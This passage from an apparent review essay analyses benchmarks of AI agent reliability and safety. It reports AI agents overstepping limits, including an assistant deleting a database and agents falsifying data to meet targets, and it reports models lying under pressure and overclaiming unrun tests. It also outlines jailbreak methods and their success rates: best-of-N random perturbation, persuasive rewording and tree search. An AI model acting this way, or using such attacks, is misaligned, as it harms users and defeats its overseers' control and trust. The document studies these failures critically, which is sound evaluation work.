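But Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model from a different company, and comparisons within one company are less clear. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, released four months later, accuracy rose by 19 points while the number of runs with a violation went from four to five. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, task failures roughly halved and violations fell from eleven to two. Counts this small are mostly noise. Even if we treat the 78 runs as independent, five violations are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%,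 so the test can't rank the newest models by how well they follow the rules and probably wouldn't detect a further halving of the rate.

Violations have become rarer, but the remaining ones are not clearly milder. The severity score weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1. The average weight was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. These averages are hard to reconcile with Rabanser and colleagues' description of most violations as low to moderate, although five runs are too few to be sure. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the most common violation is still a wrong charge or refund. The use of GPT-4o as the judge adds uncertainty because it is older than most of the models it assesses. The researchers list automatic judging as a limitation.

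When the researchers reworded the questions in GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its normal accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. These robustness scores measure whether the agent still completes the task. Nobody has yet published a similar score for whether agents still follow rules after the rules are reworded. Rabanser and colleagues think such a test would have been useful before Replit's assistant deleted the database. It could have checked whether the assistant still obeyed a reworded instruction not to delete anything.

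### Does accuracy make separate reliability scores redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate reliability scores will remain useful for some time, even if a perfect agent would not need them, because benchmark designers keep writing harder tasks. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in important ways, such as whether they fail on the same tasks each time. If an agent does, its owner can pass those tasks to a person, which isn't possible when the failures vary from run to run.

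The dashboard results for two models support this reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 have almost the same accuracy on τ-bench (59.0% and 60.3%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule in eleven runs and GPT-5.2 in four. Their robustness scores are 0.82 and 0.92, respectively.

For consistency, the objection is strong only when accuracy is very high. A task's consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², is a convex function of its success rate *p*, so an agent's average consistency can't be lower than the formula's value at its average accuracy. This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Greater capability will therefore eventually raise consistency, but an agent with 80% accuracy may still be very erratic. Accuracy sets no such minimum for rule-following when only the result is graded, because an agent can then reach 100% accuracy while skipping an identity check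 every time.

### ShellBench and everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, closes that loophole by making the rules part of the grade. It gives agents 100 everyday tasks modeled on more than ten million requests to personal assistants. In a typical task, the agent gets about 190 files, some of them out of date or contradictory, and has to produce something like a restaurant recommendation or a reply to a clinic. A language model grades 90 of the tasks against a list of correctness and safety criteria, such as leaving private details out of an email, and the agent must meet every criterion to pass. Code grades the other ten.

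Between November 7 and December 2, 2026, the researchers ran 19 models in five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. They ran 94 of the 95 combinations. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 attempts.

On average, agents passed 42.9% of single attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts on 59.9% of tasks, and all three on 26.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average of all the agents. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, at least one of three on 75.1% of tasks, and all three on 48.8%.

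GPT-6 Astra's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. It passed all three attempts in 49% of cases, failed all three in 25%, and had mixed results in the remaining 26%. If it had had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three attempts only 24% of the time (the cube of 62.5%) and failed all three 5% of the time. Pooling harnesses and effort settings does not explain much of this difference. In a single harness, Pi, GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of single attempts and passed all three 52.7% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if its chance were the same on every task.

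Concentrated failures help an owner who can identify the tasks involved, but they also mean that retries are less useful than a single success rate suggests. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, these figures come to 0.77 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.70 for the average agent.

The table gives the results for nine of the 19 models, in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | Cube of pass@1 | pass^3 | Attempts that failed a safety criterion | Correct attempts that failed a safety criterion |
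|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 24.4 | 48.8 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 23.7 | 47.0 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 10.4 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
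| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 20.6 | 7.9 |

Stronger models repeat their successes more reliably. Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 gives the chance that, if one attempt succeeds, the other two do as well. That chance is 78% for GPT-6 Astra and 45% for GPT-6 Luna, a small model from the same company. Models can still rank differently on the two measures. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is not in the table, passed more single attempts than GPT-6.2 Astra (61.4% against 58.8%) but passed all three attempts slightly less often (45.8% against 46.7%).

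### Do stronger models break fewer rules?

The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts. The share was 11.2% among attempts that met every correctness criterion and about 23% among the others. Violations were thus more common when the work contained errors, but a user who checked only correctness would have accepted 4,560 attempts that broke a rule.

Among the 19 models, those with higher pass rates tend to have fewer safety failures. The rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the two rankings are identical. This figure overstates the connection because an attempt that fails a safety criterion can't pass, so safety failures directly lower a model's pass rate.

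A fairer test separates correctness from safety. Dividing a model's published pass rate by the share of its correct attempts that also met the safety criteria gives the share of all its attempts that were correct, whether or not they were safe. The rank correlation between this share and safety among correct attempts is about 0.5, so stronger models tended to break fewer rules, but there are large exceptions. By this calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest share of correct attempts, at 68%, but ranked thirteenth of 19 on safety. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest share, at 20%, and ranked eighth on safety.

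Differences between developers seem to matter as much for safety as differences in capability. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra have very different pass rates, but similar shares of their correct attempts had safety failures (7.9% and 6.5%). GLM-5.3 Flash, from another developer, has a pass rate similar to GPT-6 Luna's, but 23.0% of its correct attempts had safety failures.

These data cover only one month, so they can't give a rate of improvement, but they include two pairs of successive OpenAI models. Among correct attempts, safety failures fell from 6.5% to 4.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 7.1% to 5.3% between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Among all attempts, safety failures stayed level in one pair (9.4% and 9.5%) and rose in the other (9.7% to 10.8%). The newer model in each pair did less correct work on average, although GPT-6.2 Astra had the best pass rate of any model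 at the highest effort setting.

The benchmark also defines "safety" broadly. Koc and colleagues list failures by criterion for 17 tasks chosen for public release. Among these, the safety criterion that agents failed most often was to arrange for someone to collect a child from school while the parent took a work call. Agents failed it in 76% of attempts at that task, and not mentioning the child was enough to fail. Other criteria are closer to the usual meaning of safety. In 24% of attempts at another task, the agent mishandled a screenshot that showed a token for uploading files to a bank, and in 15% of attempts at a third, it left credentials or other private material in files meant for outsiders. Koc and colleagues did not measure how much harm any of these failures would do.

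The grading is another reason for caution. Human annotators checked a sample of the grader's decisions and confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. If that sample is typical, around four in ten of the recorded failures are false alarms, though with only 17 cases the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds. False alarms inflate every model's violation rate, and they affect the ranking if they are more common for some models than for others. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and the OpenAI models all did well on safety. Their training may explain this, but ruling out favoritism would require a second grader from another company.

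Koc and colleagues publish pass^3, the share of tasks an agent passes in all three attempts, for whole tasks but not for the safety criteria alone. GPT-6 Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts. The share of tasks with at least one such failure in three attempts could be anywhere from 9.4%, if the same tasks fail every time, to 26%, if the risk is the same on every task. The published figures do not narrow this range, so the most thorough test of agents so far doesn't show how consistently they follow safety rules.

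### When breaking a rule helps to reach the goal

Many violations on τ-bench and ShellBench look like oversights, and one would expect a more capable agent to make fewer of them. ODCV-Bench, which Li, Fung and colleagues introduced in December 2025, tests whether an agent will break a constraint, for example by falsifying data, when doing so makes a performance target easier to meet. In one version of each scenario, the instructions explicitly require the result, while in the other the only pressure comes from the target, so misconduct is more clearly the agent's own choice.

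In nine comparisons between a model and its successor, misconduct fell in five and rose in four. If each successor were equally likely to be better or worse, at least five of the nine would improve half the time, so this count doesn't show a general trend. It also ignores the size of each change, and nine pairs are too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. By contrast, successors nearly always complete more tasks than the models they replace.

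A plausible explanation for the contrast with τ-bench is that a more capable model is better at interpreting the constraint, but also better at detecting that it could reach the target by ignoring the constraint. Whether it does so then depends on its training, not its skill. The evidence that rule-following improves with capability is fairly good when violations are oversights, but weak when they are deliberate shortcuts.

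### Longer tasks and stricter success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, which METR records on software and research tasks. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from the curve.

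Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The length at 80% reliability was shorter but had grown at almost the same rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, the lengths were 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. On this evidence, requiring more reliability delays progress by a fixed amount of time but does not reduce its rate.

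Later results fit that picture less well. In late 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Claude Opus 4.5 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was wide, from under two hours to more than 20. These estimates also predate METR's revision of its task set, and current models are much stronger. Still, they show that the two horizons need not move together from one model to the next.

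Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of such curves in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, that one failed step ruins the whole, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

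*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*).

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/69 |
| 99.9% | about 1/690 |

An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a little over four minutes. Under this model all the horizons grow at the same rate, because each is a fixed fraction of *h*. Raising the success rate on a task of a given length from 50% to 99% takes about six doublings of *h*. That is three and a half years if *h* doubles every seven months, or two years if it doubles every four. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes another 3.3 doublings.

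Ord's model implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the risk per minute differs between tasks, the ratio would always be below 32%, because the average success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent fails on the riskiest tasks, and more slowly afterwards. The same effect turns exponential curves for single prompts into a power law for a whole benchmark.

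Nobody can yet calculate a 99% horizon with any confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives about four minutes, while extending METR's S-shaped curve through the two measured horizons gives about seven seconds. Measuring the horizon directly would require hundreds of short tasks with almost no grading errors, because one faulty task in a hundred is enough to hide a 99% success rate.

METR's tasks measure capability, but Ord's arithmetic also applies to rule violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on average once per 1,000 hours of human work, at a constant rate. It will break a rule in 0.1% of tasks that take a person an hour and in about 4% of tasks that take a 40-hour week. As agents take on longer tasks, the share of tasks with a violation rises even if the hourly rate stays the same. To keep that share constant, the hourly rate must halve every time the length of the tasks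 doubles.

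## Refusals under repeated sampling and repeated attack

Anyone who gets a refusal can repeat the request as many times as they like. Even without tricks, people who do this get past refusals more often than one would expect from a benchmark that samples one answer per request.

### The same request 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test with no attacker. Researchers gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests. For each request, they sampled one answer at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1, and a grading model scored every answer for harm.

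| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers sampled more answers at temperature 1. The last four models look about equally safe on a single answer, where they are within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but after 10,000 answers they range from 18% to 74%.

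False alarms by the grader add up over this many answers, but the Olmo result suggests they are rare. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo's figure past 17.9%. The rate could be higher for the other models, which word their refusals differently.

An older model, Llama 2-7B, complied much sooner. In the test of 50 undisguised requests from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, none of the three graders counted any successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, even the strictest grader counted at least one success on half the requests.

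Ordinary users rarely repeat a request word for word, and small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In the 10,000-answer test, another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. The researchers then estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each version. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 versions. A tester who repeats one wording can therefore greatly underestimate how likely a person is to get a harmful answer by asking in a few different ways.

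### Refusals that flip

*The Instability of Safety* tested how consistently four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model answered each of 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A grader labeled each answer as refusing, partly complying or complying. On average, 24.9% of requests got more than one label. The share falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

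Many of these flips concern requests that are not clearly dangerous. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Some flips come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the grader did not give all five answers the same label.

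In the same paper, at least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 pairs of a model and a request. Among these pairs, the estimated median number of tries needed to get a first compliant answer was two. This figure describes only the weakest refusals, since a sample of 20 would seldom include a compliant answer from a model that complies once in a thousand tries.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with three open models on about 225 prompts. Broadwater sampled three answers per prompt at temperature 0, as a benchmark might, then 100 at temperature 0 and fewer at higher temperatures. Models with similar scores in the small sample differed by up to a factor of two in the large one, and the estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 answers. Broadwater concludes that small samples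 underestimate risk. This is true of the chance of seeing at least one failure, but a small sample's estimate of the failure rate per answer is unbiased, though imprecise.

Individual refusals can also change between runs while the average barely moves. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same test at temperature 0. Only 12% to 58% of answers were identical, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes nearly canceled out, so a developer who reran the benchmark could easily miss them from the overall score.

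Reasoning models have a further source of variation because they sample their reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled up to 25 answers per prompt from four such models. Outcomes varied much less with the written reasoning held fixed and only the final answer resampled. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on the reasoning it samples.

How many answers a tester needs to sample depends on the purpose of the test. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that most of the rise in observed harmful answers comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, and recommends moderate numbers as often sufficient. That is reasonable for checking a benchmark average, but not for estimating what a persistent user could get, because the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was still rising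 after thousands of tries on the open models above.

### The best-of-N attack

An attacker can add variety deliberately. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a simple attack that makes random superficial changes to a harmful request, leaving it readable, and sends it to the model. It repeats this with new changes until a grader flags a harmful answer or it reaches *N* attempts. The attack needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use earlier refusals to choose new changes.

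The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. They read every flagged answer themselves and counted it as a success if it contained relevant information, even if the information was incomplete. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they made each request once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

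These models are now old, but several of the findings bear on how refusals fail in general:

- Most of the harm came early. A run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.
- The random changes mattered more than the repetition. After 500 attempts, the attack's success rate was between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the plain request, depending on the model.
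- A successful prompt was not a reliable key. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.
- Much the same requests were hard for every model. The rank correlation of difficulty between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, although it was lower for the model with circuit breaking.

Setting the temperature to 0 did little to stop the attack, because the changing input supplied enough variation by itself. On text, the attack's success rate fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points.

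### A large gain on one attempt and a small gain on many

Hughes and colleagues found that a short formula fitted the attack success rate (ASR) well on most of these models:

−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

The logarithm is natural. At *N* = 1 the success rate is e⁻ᵃ, so a higher *a* means a safer model on a single attempt. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the success rate rises with additional attempts. Feng and colleagues show that at high success rates the formula agrees with the power law they derived from a Beta distribution, with *b* corresponding to *α*. In the fits, *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied widely.

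This has an awkward consequence for developers. Suppose better training doubles an invented model's *a* from 4 to 8 and leaves *b* unchanged at 0.3.

| Attempts | Success with *a* = 4 | Success with *a* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 60% |

The success rate falls by a factor of 55 on one attempt, but by a factor of only 1.3 over 10,000 attempts. The attacker needs 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts to get the same result, which is about ten times as many when *b* = 0.3. That would deter a casual user and give a provider more chances to notice and suspend the account, but an attacker with enough accounts can still make the extra attempts.

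If training instead halved *b* to 0.15 and left *a* at 4, a single-attempt test would show no change, while attack success over 10,000 attempts would fall from 78% to 37%. Developers who publish only single-attempt refusal rates would miss this improvement.

The formula is only approximate. Hughes and colleagues left the first five points of each curve out of their fits, so the formula's values for a single attempt are extrapolations. When they used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success at 10,000, the average error on text was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. The measured curves for Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus flattened artificially because the software stopped trying a request once the grader flagged an answer. If a person later overruled the grader, the request was still counted as unbroken.

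### Automated attacks on recent frontier models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, with 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks. Five frontier models from different companies then graded every answer that an initial scorer had flagged, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of them judged the answer harmful.

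Some attacks used fixed templates that disguised every request in the same few ways. In others, the attacking model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive. The strongest was a tree search, in which the attacker tried several rewordings, read the replies, and developed only the promising versions, for up to three rounds. Franco counts a whole search as one attempt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
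|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Share of attempts that drew any reply | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Persuasion, where the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, where the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The first two attacks in the table get no feedback from the model. Franco's conclusion that fixed templates are almost fully neutralized applies to an attacker who tries each template once. It can't be extended to thousands of repetitions, which Franco did not test. Depending on how Fable 5's 17 failures are spread over requests, 10,000 attempts on each request could succeed at least once on as few as a handful of requests or as many as 97% of them.

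Adaptive attacks still work on all three models. About half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first round. Franco infers that deeper searching brings diminishing returns, but the test allowed only three rounds, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who keeps going for days.

These percentages are far below those of Hughes and colleagues, but comparing the two studies can't measure progress between 2024 and 2026 because their methods differ. Each search in Franco's test used a few dozen prompts at most, while the earlier attack used up to 10,000. The studies also used different requests, and Franco's test had a stricter standard for a successful attack. It required four of five graders to agree, whereas the earlier study counted any response that contained relevant information.

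Franco's comparison among the three models is more informative. Across persuasion and tree search, the attack success rate was 5.8% against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate regardless of how many graders had to agree that an attack succeeded. The order of the other two depends on that number, since Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two graders were enough.

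Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it returned nothing. Among the searches that drew a non-empty reply, its success rate was about the same as Opus 4.8's. An empty reply does keep harmful material from the attacker, so the unadjusted figures are the right measure of how much harm gets through. They don't show how empty replies affect ordinary users, because Franco did not test harmless requests. The adjusted figures, which exclude empty replies, are also limited because each model replied to a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have returned nothing on the ones where it was most likely to fail.

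The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than the table suggests, because Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all success rates roughly equally, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often and tree search less than twice as often. This argument is not conclusive, because in the persuasion attack the attacker gets only one try and no feedback. Its success depends entirely on how well it writes, so a better writer might gain most on persuasion. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

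Even so, a better attacker cannot explain why some results improved. The success rate of tree search attacks on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, while that of persuasion attacks on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A single score for each release would hide both changes.

Nobody has checked the grading by hand on a large scale. Franco read a random sample of answers that all five graders had marked as harmful and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. Graders that look for refusal phrases, or read only the first lines, would mark these answers as safe.

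### Do newer models hold out longer?

No published study seems to have tested several generations of one developer's frontier models on the same requests, repeating each request hundreds or thousands of times. That comparison is needed to measure how fast resistance to persistent attackers improves. The available evidence comes from smaller models, other kinds of attacks, and pairs of models that happen to appear in the same test.

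The closest match to this question is *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026). Mitra ran the same automated search for attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models, with three runs per model and 200 rounds of 50 attempts per run. The search keeps the best attack it finds for each combination of method and type of harm, and the success rate is the share of these attacks that drew a harmful answer. Mitra also sent each model 400 plain requests, once each.

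| Model and year | Parameters | Plain requests | After the search | Cybercrime, after the search | Misinformation, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2024 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2, 2024 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 2% | 53% |

Gemma 4 resisted the search best, but Gemma 3 did worse than both of its predecessors. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disturbed its safety training, although Gemma 4 also accepts images. Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and the results for Gemma 2 ranged from 10% to 31%. Still, all three runs on Gemma 3 were worse than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. A small model graded the answers, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 that the small one had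 labeled harmful.

From the first generation to the last, success on plain requests hardly changed, while success after the search fell by about 40%. Refusals improved more against a persistent attacker than on a single attempt, the opposite of the example with *a* and *b*.

Mitra also found that attacks rarely transfer between model generations, which complicates any claim of progress based on old attacks. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks drew a harmful answer when replayed against a different generation from the one they were developed on. On Gemma 3, these replayed attacks succeeded at most 6.7% of the time, so a test built from them would have made it look robust. But a new search broke Gemma 3 more often than any other model in the family.

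*JailMeter* (2026) reports more favorable results. It reran 11 published attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer releases. Developers have had time to train against these methods, which may explain part of the decline. The paper also found that smaller models sometimes resisted better because they could not follow an attack's complicated instructions. Greater capability can therefore make a model easier to misuse unless its refusals also improve.

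Hughes and colleagues' data include one comparison of successive models under the same attack. When they put the requests into images and allowed 7,200 attempts, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests against Claude 3 Opus and 33% against the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large gains against a persistent attacker are therefore possible, at least for image inputs. With text inputs, the attack still succeeded on 78% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

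*The Instability of Safety* includes another pair of models, tested with no attacker and only 20 answers per request. Qwen2.5-7B refused in 81.3% of its answers and its successor, Qwen3-8B, in 92.5%, so the share of answers that did not fully refuse fell by a factor of 2.5. But the share of requests on which the label changed between answers was 26.3% for the older model and 27.7% for the newer one, a difference within the margin of error. Qwen3-8B therefore refused more often than its predecessor but was no more consistent when a request was repeated.

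## Honesty and instruction adherence across models

A tester can usually tell whether a model has refused a request. Honesty is harder to grade because the same false sentence may be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. Instruction adherence is easier to check, at least when a program can count the words in an answer or look for an email that the model was told not to send. But people usually give several instructions, and a model that nearly always follows each one can still break at least one quite often.

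### Lies, errors and overclaims

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to make someone accept it as true. In an error, the model repeats something false that it believes. A model overclaims when it reports work it didn't do or knowledge it doesn't have, such as by saying that all the tests passed when it ran none. An overclaim can be a lie or an error, depending on whether the model has lost track of what it did.

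A model that knows more makes fewer errors, but it doesn't necessarily lie less, since it can know the right answer and still give a wrong one. Ren and colleagues criticize developers for presenting tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes better-informed models look more honest.

Whether language models believe anything in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition. A model believes an answer if it gives that answer consistently when it is not pressured to say something else.

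### Lying under pressure

MASK contains 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A grading model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares them. The example counts as a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, but not if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief.

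Among ten well-known models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have dodged or shown no clear belief in over a quarter of them.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that scale gives models more knowledge without making them less likely to lie. The negative correlation may be partly due to the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying, and small models presumably have fewer consistent beliefs. Better instruction-following could also raise a model's lying rate, because a model fails some MASK examples by doing what it is told. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest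 Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, the system prompt gives the model a fact in confidence and encourages it to tell the user something else. In another, the user asks for disinformation.

The results look better within a single company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.6% against 33.4%), and DeepSeek-R1 less often than DeepSeek-V3 (42.9% against 53.5%). GPT-4.5 Preview and GPT-4o were about level, at 43.5% and 44.5%. That one-point difference isn't meaningful, because when Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, they disagreed with the automatic result in about one case in seven.

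Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on pre-release testing, gives more recent results. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, but on MASK it lied more often than Opus 4.8 and an earlier model called Mythos Preview, though less often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic used the public examples, not the 500 that Ren and colleagues hold back to detect overfitting, so training on similar prompts may explain some of the improvement since Opus 4.6. Even so, the order of these models fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable it is.

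### Guessing and abstaining

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. The researchers show that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text were error-free.

They argue that models keep guessing after further training because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of guessing right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Training for the highest score therefore produces a model that always guesses.

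Deducting points for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and abstaining earns zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *c* = 9, it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. A more capable model has to guess on fewer questions, but its incentive on those questions is the same.

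How much a wrong answer costs can also decide which model looks better. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Abstained | 50 | 15 |
| Correct minus wrong | 30 | 35 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 17% | 63% |

The bold model scores higher than the cautious one on plain accuracy and on correct answers minus wrong answers. But it makes two and a half times as many false statements, and it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. If each wrong answer loses more than one and a third points, the cautious model scores higher.

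Anthropic's results show a milder version of this contrast. The company tested its models on four sets of factual questions without web access and scored them by the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. Mythos 5 beat every earlier Claude model on two sets and matched the best of them, Mythos Preview, on the other two. But Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on three of the four. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining when uncertain, whereas Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly.

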